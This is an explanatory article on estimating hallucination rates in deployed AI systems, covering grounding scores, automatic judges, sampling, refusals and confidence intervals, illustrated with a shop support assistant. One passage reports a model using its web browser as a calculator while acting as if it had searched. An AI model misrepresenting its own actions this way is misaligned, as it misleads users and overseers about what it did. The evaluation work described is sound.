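# Measuring hallucination rates in deployed AI systems with grounding scores and user feedback

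## Hallucination rates, grounding scores and user feedback

A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that an AI system presents as fact. The term usually applies to large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and write answers one fragment of a word at a time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" and gives the example of a popular chatbot that supplied three different wrong titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation. Operators, the companies and public bodies that run these systems, want to know the true error rate, which is the share of answers in live use, or of single statements within those answers, that are factually wrong.

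For example, an online kitchenware shop might run a support assistant that answers customers from the shop's policy documents on returns, delivery and warranties. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant replies that she has 30 days and that the shop pays the postage. A claim is a single checkable factual statement taken from an answer, and this answer contains two. If the first is true and the second false, only someone who knows the shop's actual rules can tell. That person's verdict on a claim or an answer is its truth label.

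### Why truth labels are scarce

Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes the rate as an expected value. Let M be the model, x a question from the stream of questions that it receives, and H(M, x) an indicator that equals 1 if the output contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. The rate is then

R(M) = E[H(M, x)],

and the average of H over a sample of questions estimates it. All the difficulty is in H. Gumaan defines it by comparison with an oracle, an imagined source that gives a truthful answer to every question. The definition also ties the rate to the questions as much as to the model. If the shop's customers start asking about customs duties instead of kettles, the true error rate can change although nobody has touched the assistant.

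A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key written in advance, which takes the place of the oracle and makes it possible to calculate an error rate. SimpleQA, for instance, consists of short factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 75 percent of them wrongly and declined to answer 1 percent, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent wrongly and declined 52 percent.

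Users' questions come without reference answers, so someone with the right knowledge has to check each response. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) describes expert labelling as often difficult, costly and slow. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) collected models' answers to 76 general questions, such as when to harvest chestnuts, and split them into claims. A language model with web search first labelled the claims, and six students then spent about three hours each rechecking only those it had marked as false or unverifiable. When two annotators independently labelled the same 100 claims for truth, they agreed on 87.

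It may also take a long time to find out whether an AI system's output was correct. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied deployed agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Tests can show within minutes whether a program works, but an insurance agent's mistakes in handling paperwork come to light through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed for the study had no benchmark set.

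### What operators watch instead

Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74 percent relied on people to check outputs and 52 percent used a language model as a judge, many of them alongside human checks. In many of these systems, an expert approves each suggestion before anything happens, and so produces labels as part of the job. The shop's support assistant writes straight to the customer without that review, so the 74 percent figure is less reassuring for the shop.

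van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen collected feedback from users, commonly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though six doubted that such simple signals were of much use. One, who worked on legal research, objected that a thumb cannot show which of many possible failures occurred. Three used a language model as a judge, and one of these checked whether a chatbot's answers were "grounded in the retrieved information". The interviews date from early 2025, and judges have probably become more common since.

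These signals come from user feedback and automatic judges. User feedback covers ratings, error reports, corrections customers type into the chat, and behaviour such as asking the same question again. An automatic judge is a model, either a small classifier or a large language model, that labels claims or answers as supported, true or false. Users and judges can both flag an answer as faulty. The raw rate is the uncorrected share of answers that one of them flags. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quantity that the operator cannot measure directly.

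An audit sample is a random sample of live answers that people check for truth. Teams use it to correct the raw rate, and it is usually small because labels are expensive. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have something close to one. Their judge sends experts the answers it is least confident about, and the experts also review a random share of the confident ones. The doubtful answers alone would badly inflate the error rate, since they were selected because they looked wrong.

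### Retrieval, support and truth

The shop's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component compares each question with the policy documents and picks out a few passages that look relevant. The system puts the question and these passages in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from both. The passages are the source documents for that answer, meaning the text that the system retrieved or received and that a judge can check the answer against. Retrieval gives the model access to rules that were not in its training data, such as the shop's postage terms. The model can still use what it learned in training, so an answer can mix the two. Rudd and colleagues advise operators to find out whether a correct answer came from the retrieved passages or from training, because correct answers from training can hide a failing search.

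A grounding score is an automatic measure of how much of an answer the source documents support. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that takes an answer and a set of reference texts and returns a number from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the fraction of claims for which it found support. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every answer. In one example, the reference texts name Leonardo DiCaprio and Kate Winslet as the stars of the film *Titanic*. A two-sentence answer that correctly names the director but gives the stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet scores 0.54. The service doesn't check whether the reference texts, which it calls "facts", are true, so an answer that repeated an error in them would score well.

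Support and truth are therefore separate properties. Fadeeva and colleagues call them faithfulness and factuality and point out that a claim may have either without the other. That makes four cases, shown here with hypothetical claims from the shop's assistant.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source documents** | "You can return unused goods within 30 days." The returns page gives 30 days, and that is the rule. | "Delivery to the islands is free." The delivery page promises this, but the shop ended the offer in spring. |
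| **Unsupported** | "Vinegar removes limescale from a kettle." No policy page mentions it; the model knew it from training. | "The shop pays the postage on returns." No page mentions it, and the shop does not pay. |

A grounding score separates the rows of this table, and the true error rate separates the columns. The two coincide only if the top right and bottom left cells are empty, which would require documents without mistakes and a model that never adds true information from outside them.

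The unsupported row holds two kinds of claim. Some contradict the documents, as when the page gives 30 days and the assistant gives 60, and others add something that isn't in them. Gumaan uses the common names for these, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, though an added claim may be true. In Fadeeva and colleagues' data, contradictions made up less than 5 percent of claims.

The same paper splits the probability that a claim is true into a supported and an unsupported part. Turned round to count errors, the split reads

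share false = S × f₁ + (1 − S) × f₂,

where S is the share of claims that the documents support, f₁ the share of supported claims that are false, and f₂ the share of unsupported claims that are false. A grounding score estimates S and gives no information about f₁ or f₂. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the documents support 80 percent of the assistant's claims, let 5 percent of the supported claims be false, and let 10 percent of the unsupported ones be false. The error rate is 4 + 2 = 6 percent. Now let the policy pages go out of date, so that 20 percent of supported claims are false. The error rate rises to 16 + 2 = 18 percent, and the grounding score is still 0.80.

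In measured data, too, many unsupported claims can be true. For the small model Llama 3B Instruct, Fadeeva and colleagues labelled 91.0 percent of claims true, 5.8 percent false and the rest unverifiable, yet the retrieved passages supported only 37.3 percent. An operator who counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination would have reported a rate of 62.6 percent, more than ten times the share of false claims. At least 53 percent of all claims must have been both unsupported and true. This gap arose partly because the prompt asked the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. A shop would ask its model to rely on the passages instead and should see a smaller gap, though how much smaller would have to be measured.

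The usual terms make the two properties easy to confuse. Google Cloud also describes its support score as a sign of the "overall accuracy" of a response. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns "no" if a response "contains hallucinations", meaning statements that the retrieved text doesn't support. Microsoft's definition, in the file *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, also counts the omission of critical details, so an answer whose claims are all true and supported can lose marks for being incomplete.

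Research papers also count unsupported claims as hallucinations. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 33.1 percent on one set of factual questions, which is 100 percent minus the 66.9 percent of claims that were supported. The paper attributes the high rate to short numerical answers whose units or year of data differed slightly from the source, rather than to factual failure. This may well be right, but the score cannot confirm it, because a figure from a newer edition and a plainly wrong figure both count as unsupported.

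Even a score called factuality may measure support rather than truth. *Listen to the Context* (2025) checks faithfulness against the passages that the system retrieved, and factuality against the whole knowledge base. For the shop, the wider check would support a true claim whose page the search had missed, but it would still pass the claim about free delivery to the islands. A response can also count as incorrect because it is unhelpful, even if it contains no hallucination. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, notes that a faithful response can be incorrect because it admits to missing evidence on a question that it should have answered.

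### How a judge's mistakes distort the count

Suppose the shop gets a judge that assesses truth directly but still makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it leaves unflagged. How these two affect the raw rate depends on the base rate of wrong answers, which is the true error rate. In an example, again with invented numbers, the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

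| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **Judge does not flag** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raw rate is 13.5 percent, while the true error rate is 5 percent. The judge wrongly flags only one in ten correct answers, but correct answers are so common that these false flags outnumber the real errors it catches by more than two to one. Of the 135 flags in every 1,000 answers, only 40 are right. Fadeeva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their automatic labels with human ones. About 90 percent of the "true" labels were right, against roughly 40 percent of the "false" and "unverifiable" ones. False claims were rare in their data, which by itself lowers the share of "false" labels that are right.

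User flags also have a sensitivity and a specificity. Sensitivity falls because customers who believe a false answer have no reason to flag it. Specificity falls when customers press thumbs-down on a correct answer they dislike, as they may when told that their warranty has run out. Rudd and colleagues warn that feedback leans towards negative experiences, which may not be factual errors.

Operators cannot calculate a judge's sensitivity or specificity from its flags alone, because both require truth labels. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, therefore recommends that operators validate a judge's scores against human labels before basing any claim about quality on them.

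### Three tests of a proxy

van der Maden and colleagues separate four things that discussions of evaluation tend to run together. Applied to the shop, the construct is what the operator cares about, the factual correctness of live answers. A measurement turns the construct into data, for example through thumbs or a judge's labels. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, such as the raw rate, and a criterion is the threshold that counts as acceptable, say 2 percent. The step from construct to measurement rests on assumptions, and the data may turn out to describe something else. A proxy is valid to the extent that this does not happen, but "valid" can mean at least three things here, and a proxy may be valid in one sense and useless in another.

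A proxy passes the level test if its rate matches the true error rate. A raw rate of 13.5 percent fails when the true error rate is 5 percent. The level matters to an operator who wants to publish a rate or compare it with a criterion.

A proxy passes the ranking test if the system with the higher true error rate also looks worse on the proxy, even if the proxy gets the rates themselves wrong. The judge in the count table is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a correct one, so it would pass if its sensitivity and specificity were the same on both systems. A grounding score can fail the test. Suppose one version of the assistant only repeats policy pages, some of them out of date, so that 98 percent of its claims are supported and 8 percent are false. Another version adds sound advice about kettles, and 80 percent of its claims are supported and 3 percent are false. The first version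 gets the higher grounding score, although customers are better off with the second.

The third test is whether the proxy tracks changes in a single system over time. It should change when the true error rate changes and otherwise stay the same. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on a Monday but doesn't update the returns page until Friday. Until then, the assistant gives customers the wrong period, but the grounding score doesn't change because the source documents still support the answer. The score can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the operator sets the search to fetch two passages instead of five, true claims lose their support and the score drops, although the answers may be no worse. User feedback has the same problem, since a more prominent thumbs-down button will bring in more flags on the same answers.

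A proxy can also move in the same direction as the true error rate but by a different amount. If the true error rate in the count table rose from 5 to 20 percent, the same judge would flag 160 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, for a raw rate of 24 percent. The raw rate would less than double while the true error rate quadrupled. That rise may be enough to set off an alarm, but an operator who relied on it would badly underestimate how much errors had increased.

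## Choosing what to count and which conversations to check

The operator has to decide what to count as an error, which answers to include in the total, and which and how many conversations to check. These decisions can multiply the reported rate even when the assistant hasn't changed. It is best to make them before seeing any labels, since afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever options make the rate look best.

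### Claims or answers

The shop can report the share of claims that are false, or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. Suppose each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others. An answer with k claims is then free of errors with probability (1 − p)^k, so

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 2 percent of claims are false, 5.9 percent of three-claim answers contain an error, as do 13.2 percent of seven-claim answers and 26.1 percent of fifteen-claim answers. When it announced GPT-5.2, OpenAI likewise explained that the model's claim-level error rates are far lower than its answer-level rates because most answers contain several claims.

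The answer-level rate is closer to what a customer experiences, since one wrong postage rule can spoil an otherwise correct reply. It also tends to rise as answers include more claims. If a new version of the assistant halves the share of false claims to 1 percent but makes 14 claims per answer instead of seven, the answer-level rate falls only from 13.2 to 13.1 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a similar case. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it made more claims per answer.

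The claim-level rate makes short and long answers easier to compare, and each checked answer yields several labels. But padding answers with safe statements lowers the rate. The rate also depends on how finely the checkers split sentences. For example, "You can return unused goods within 30 days" is one claim or two, depending on whether "unused" counts separately.

Using the formula to convert between claim-level and answer-level rates is unsafe because errors cluster. When the search fetches an outdated returns page, several claims in the same answer go wrong together. Suppose 1,000 answers contain seven claims each, and 140 of the 7,000 claims are false. If the errors are independent, about 132 answers contain at least one false claim. If false claims always come seven to an answer, only 20 answers do, and if no answer has more than one, 140 do. A claim-level rate of 2 percent is therefore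 compatible with an answer-level rate anywhere from 2 to 14 percent.

Published figures also depart from the formula. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of incorrect claims, the number of correct claims per answer and the share of answers with a major error for four models. The two middle columns below are calculated from the chart.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Answers with a major error |
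|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |

The formula gives three to six times the reported share. Clustering probably explains part of the gap, and so does variation in the number of claims per answer, which makes the formula overstate the share. The rest comes from a difference in the severity of the errors counted. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the claim-level rate covers minor and major errors, while the answer-level rate covers only major ones. The chart doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

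The size of an improvement can also depend on whether you count all incorrect claims or only answers with a major error. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 65 percent and the share of answers with a major error fell by 78 percent. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, they fell by 26 and 44 percent. An automatic judge with web access labeled all of these errors. People who independently assessed the claims it had extracted agreed with it on 75 percent of them. OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did.

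For the shop, a major error might be one that would make a customer lose money or miss a deadline if she acted on it. Telling her she has 60 days to return a kettle when she has 30 is major, while getting the name of the returns form slightly wrong is minor. Counting every error leaves the checkers with fewer borderline decisions, but counting only major errors gives a rate closer to the harm done. If the checkers label each claim and record how serious each error is, the shop can calculate all of these rates from the same work. This takes longer than judging each answer as a whole, where a checker can stop at the first major error.

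### Whether refusals count

An assistant that replies "I can't find that in our policies" has made no error about the policy, but it hasn't answered the question either. If refusals stay in the total, every refusal lowers the error rate, and an assistant that refused everything would score a perfect zero. If the operator leaves them out, the rate covers only attempted answers:

errors per attempted answer = wrong ÷ (right + wrong).

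Including refusals in the total changes how models compare on SimpleQA. By OpenAI's figures, for every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and got 75 wrong (76 percent of attempts), while gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 and got 26 wrong (54 percent). The newer model's error rate is about a third of the older one's across all questions, but about seven tenths of it across attempted questions. The table adds two more models from the GPT-5 system card, with their refusals calculated as the remainder after correct and wrong answers.

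| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |

The choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. The small gpt-5-thinking-nano looks better than gpt-5-thinking when errors are measured over all questions, with 31 percent wrong against 40 percent. It looks far worse when only attempted answers are counted, with 74 percent wrong against 42 percent. Ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. These figures are from 2025 and cover models working without web access, so they are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for describing current systems.

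The shop can use the error rate over all questions to see how often a customer who asks something comes away misinformed, while a customer who already has a reply can use the rate over attempted answers to judge how far to trust it. Neither rate can be interpreted without the refusal rate, because a drop in errors could come from better answers or from more refusals.

Scoring live conversations also requires rules for cases that benchmarks avoid. "We have no policy on customs duties" is a factual claim rather than a refusal, and it is false if a page with that policy exists. A reply that answers half the question and declines the other half counts as an attempt. Greetings and thank-you messages contain no claims, and if they make up half of all replies, a shop that includes them in the total will halve its measured error rate. The claim-level rate avoids much of this problem because a reply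 without claims adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

### Drawing the sample

In a uniform sample, every eligible answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong answers in the sample estimates the true error rate without adjustment. That is a strong reason to start with one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled user messages from ChatGPT this way, so a conversation with ten messages had ten chances of selection. If the shop instead sampled conversations and checked only the last answer in each, it would measure the error rate for final answers. Those may be unusual, since some customers leave because the answer was good and others because they have given up.

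The sample can represent only the conversations that were eligible. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, and they describe their estimates as most representative of the conversations that remained. If the shop also excluded attachments, it would miss every conversation in which a customer sends a photograph of a broken kettle, including many of the warranty questions.

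Uniform sampling requires a lot of labeling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that a random sample gives an unbiased but highly variable estimate when defects are rare, because most of the labels go to answers with nothing wrong. Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups by topic or risk and draws a chosen number from each. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator has to weight each group's error rate by its share of live traffic.

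Suppose 90 percent of the shop's answers concern delivery and returns and 10 percent concern warranties. The shop checks 200 of each and finds two wrong answers about delivery and returns and 40 about warranties. Pooling the sample gives an error rate of 42 in 400, or 10.5 percent. Weighting each category by its share of all answers gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percent. This overall estimate is only a little more precise than one from a uniform sample of 400, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.8. The warranty estimate improves much more, with a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 6.3, because a uniform sample would contain only about 40 warranty answers.

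An operator can go further and give each answer its own chance of selection, for example a higher one if an automatic judge flags it as doubtful. The operator then weights each checked answer by its original probability of selection divided by its new one. *Label-Efficient Monitoring* notes that the ideal probabilities depend on the labels the sample is meant to collect, so any real scheme uses a guess.

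A bad guess about which answers are risky does limited damage. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples content partly by a model's risk score. In simulation, it produced clearly narrower ranges of uncertainty than uniform sampling. When the operators replaced the risk model in live use, the ranges changed modestly in width and the estimated level did not shift. However, every case that could fail must keep some chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concerns very rare failures, sets this requirement and mixes the risk-based sample with draws from the ordinary distribution. If the shop never checked answers that its judge had passed, no weighting could recover the errors among them.

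The judge's reliability can also guide how many human reviews each stratum gets. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer to strata where the judge predicts human ratings well. It finds the largest savings when the judge does well in some strata and badly in others. Combining human and judge labels means correcting for the judge's mistakes, which requires human-checked answers from every stratum.

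Sampling by topic is useful if error rates differ between topics, and they can differ a lot. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) hand-labelled 400 real dialogues, each with two questions and two answers, to build a dataset called AuthenHallu. Of the 800 exchanges, 251 (31.4 percent) contained a hallucination. The rate reached 60 percent for mathematics and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars.

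These figures are not estimates of how often current chatbots are wrong. The dialogues come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Ren and colleagues kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges and no redacted or unsafe content, and removed very short or very long questions, which left about 48,000 dialogues. They grouped these by topic and dropped the groups that mainly involved writing stories or code, which are hard to judge objectively, leaving about 25,600. They sampled each remaining group in proportion to its size, but chose the dialogues nearest the group's centre instead of drawing at random. For example, they took the 32 most typical dialogues from a group of 2,062. Unusual questions had almost no chance of selection, so it is unclear from the data whether models handle them better or worse.

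The definition is also broader than factual error. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 (19.6 percent of all exchanges) conflicted with facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request. For example, a model asked how to make a drug described its effects instead, and that description may have been entirely true. The remaining nine contradicted themselves or earlier parts of the dialogue. The rates by topic are based on an average of only about 17 dialogues each, since the 400 dialogues cover 24 topics. The labels are uncertain too. Three annotators labelled half of the dialogues, with a kappa of 0.591 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a single annotator labelled the other half.

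OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a newer breakdown by topic. It reports a hallucination rate below 1 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in all five areas it covers, including tax, law and current events. An automatic judge assigned those labels, and the topics, models and definitions all differ from AuthenHallu's, so the difference between 60 percent and 1 percent doesn't measure progress.

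Some test sets contain only conversations that users have reported as wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses one and warns that error rates on this set should not be taken as rates in production.

### Re-running old conversations

An operator can estimate a new model's hallucination rate before release by having it answer old conversations. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a new final answer for each conversation, and an automatic judge labelled the results. The labels covered disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, not factual accuracy in general, but the same procedure would work for that too.

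The method uses questions that people really asked, so evaluators don't have to guess what users will ask. OpenAI says the method is limited because traffic changes over time, as do the company's systems for processing and labelling it, and because the full context of a conversation is hard to reconstruct. OpenAI also notes that the test covers only the model, without the other safeguards between it and the user.

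Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts by predicting how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the live measurements. They made similar comparisons for earlier releases. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates, and when a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, they got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, but they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours that did change. An automatic judge labelled the answers used for both the predicted and the live rates, so the comparison shows how well one raw rate predicts the other, but not how close either is to the true rate.

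The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own live conversations again. Because the model and questions were unchanged, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Differences between old and new questions mattered less, though rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. For this reason, the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, but they caution that OpenAI also changed instructions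 and settings during those weeks.

Removing personal details can cause errors. The GPT-5.5 card reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts on re-run conversations, but OpenAI suspects that de-identification caused false flags by the judge, and that it may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking differently. The card doesn't explain how, but missing details may make a true statement look invented. For instance, if the shop deleted the order date from a customer's message, a judge might flag a correctly calculated return deadline as fabricated. OpenAI calls the procedure experimental and acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

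If the shop re-runs old customer questions through a new model, it has to decide which policy pages the model sees and what date its answers should be correct for. For example, a question asked in October about a sale that ended in November has a different correct answer in December. The re-run also stops after one new answer, so it can't show what the customer would have asked next. Re-runs are useful for screening a new version, but the audit sample still has to come from live answers after the release.

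### How many answers to check

The checked answers are only a sample, so the rate needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. If the checkers find 5 percent of answers wrong, a standard method known as the Wilson interval gives these ranges:

| Answers checked | Wrong | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
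| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. The shop found only five wrong answers among the 100 it checked, but that sample is too small to tell whether its overall error rate is within the 10 percent limit.

The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, using the normal distribution as an approximation. With two wrong answers in 100 it gives a range from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval gives 0.6 to 7.0 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the familiar method for fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.)

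Even if the checkers find no errors, the true error rate may not be zero. If that rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 answers without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and showing that it is below 0.5 percent would take 600 answers without an error.

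Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, where it is much less reassuring because the samples are smaller. If only 30 of the shop's 300 answers concerned warranties, the error rate for warranties could be about 10 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the rule to samples larger than 30 and recommends considering how thorough the search for harm was. A checker at the shop who doesn't know the warranty terms would find no errors in the warranty answers even if there were some.

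All of these calculations treat the answers as independent. Several answers to one customer are not, because she may ask about the same outdated page three times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, and the same formula works for answers grouped by customer:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, and n is the number of answers. Each s is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and s̄ is the average of the s values. The sum runs over all pairs of different answers from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If errors within groups are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If the answers in each group are either all correct or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation.

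In AuthenHallu, for example, the 251 hallucinations fall in 163 of the 400 dialogues, or 40.8 percent, compared with about 53 percent if they had occurred independently. So 88 dialogues had two hallucinations and 75 had one. Applying the formula raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points, which means the 800 exchanges carry about as much information as 510 independent ones. This calculation shows only the effect of clustering, because the dialogues were not a random sample.

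The shop could avoid the problem by checking one answer per customer, but it would then need to weight each answer by the number that customer had received, or customers who ask often would count for too little. Claim-level rates need the same adjustment even if every customer appears only once, because the claims in one answer form a group. If the shop checks 400 answers with seven claims each, its 2,800 labels may give little more information than 400 independent claims would.

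## Scoring answers against source documents

People at the shop can check a few hundred answers a month, but a program can compute a grounding score for every answer. The program splits an answer into claims, pairs each claim with passages from the source documents, decides which claims the passages support, combines those decisions into a score, and flags the answer if the score is too low. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

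### From an answer to a score

Suppose a customer finds white flakes in her new kettle and asks whether she can send it back. The assistant replies: "You have 30 days from delivery to return the kettle. We refund your card, and the money arrives within a week. The white flakes inside are only limescale. The kettle also has a two-year warranty."

A language model usually splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone ("the money" becomes "the refund"). The program then pairs every claim with every retrieved passage. An automatic judge scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and the program keeps the highest score for each claim. The passages and numbers below are invented for illustration.

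| Claim | Closest passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has 30 days from delivery to return the kettle. | "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery." | 0.97 |
| The shop refunds her card. | "We refund the original payment method." | 0.72 |
| The refund arrives within a week. | "Refunds take five working days." | 0.55 |
| The white flakes are limescale. | None | 0.08 |
| The kettle has a two-year warranty. | "All kettles carry a two-year warranty." | 0.95 |

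A claim counts as supported if its number reaches a threshold t, and the score is the supported share:

grounding score = claims with support of at least t ÷ all claims.

With the threshold t at 0.6, three of the five claims pass and the answer scores 0.60. Lowering t to 0.5 raises the score to 0.80, and raising t to 0.8 lowers it to 0.40. Some systems average the support numbers instead of using a threshold, which gives 0.65 here. Others take the lowest number, 0.08, on the grounds that one poorly supported claim makes the whole answer unreliable.

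A second threshold determines which answers are flagged. If the shop flags every answer that scores below 0.7, this answer passes when t is 0.5 and is flagged when t is 0.6.

How the program splits the answer matters as much as the threshold. Suppose it checks whole sentences instead of claims and keeps t at 0.6. The second sentence fails because half of it lacks support, so two of four sentences pass and the score is 0.50. A finer split might break the first sentence into three claims: that she can return the kettle, that she has 30 days, and that the period starts on delivery. Five of seven claims then pass, for a score of 0.71, and the shop no longer flags the answer.

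An operator who reports one score for many answers must also decide how to count answers that contain no claims. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* includes a test of 150 questions about current events, many of which rest on a false premise. The system correctly rejected the premise in 116 cases, and each of those answers scored zero for both supported and unsupported claims. Including these zeros made the system look both badly grounded and almost free of hallucinations. The reported grounding score was 19.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the 34 answers that stated facts, and the reported hallucination rate fell from 15.5 to 3.5 percent.

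### What three hosted services report

Google Cloud's service follows these steps fairly closely. It accepts up to 200 reference texts per check, and the operator can set a citation threshold, above which a reference text counts as evidence for a claim. In *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*, the Japanese edition of Google Cloud's guide, the default is 0.6, and a higher value yields fewer but stronger citations. The service also leaves out claims it classifies as not needing a check, according to a copy of the interface file in Rust Digger's *grounded generation service.proto*. An operator who compares its support score with another service's therefore needs to know which claims each score covers.

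Microsoft instead reports the share of the text that is ungrounded, so 0 is the best result and 1 the worst. The sample output in Microsoft's *Quickstart* flags a single fragment, "12/hour.", and gives an ungrounded share of 1. Because the score is a share of text, a long unsupported sentence presumably counts for more than a short one. In 2024, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* recommended submitting text mainly in English because the company couldn't guarantee the same quality in other languages.

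A filter from Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each response two scores from 0 to 1, one for grounding in the source and one for relevance to the question (*GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*). The operator sets a threshold for each. *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* describes the threshold as the minimum confidence at which a response counts as grounded. If the threshold is 0.6, the filter treats any response with a lower score as a hallucination and blocks it.

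| Service | What a value of 0.8 means |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, support score | Roughly 80 percent of the claims have support |
| Microsoft, ungrounded share | 80 percent of the text lacks support |
| AWS, grounding score | The filter's confidence that the response is grounded is 0.8 |

The shop can't compare these numbers with one another or apply the same threshold to all of them. It must also pick a service that suits its conversations. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists summaries, paraphrases and question answering as supported uses, but only the standard tier handles conversational responses. If the filter blocks low-scoring answers before customers see them, the shop also has to decide whether its hallucination rate covers all the answers the assistant generated or only those it delivered.

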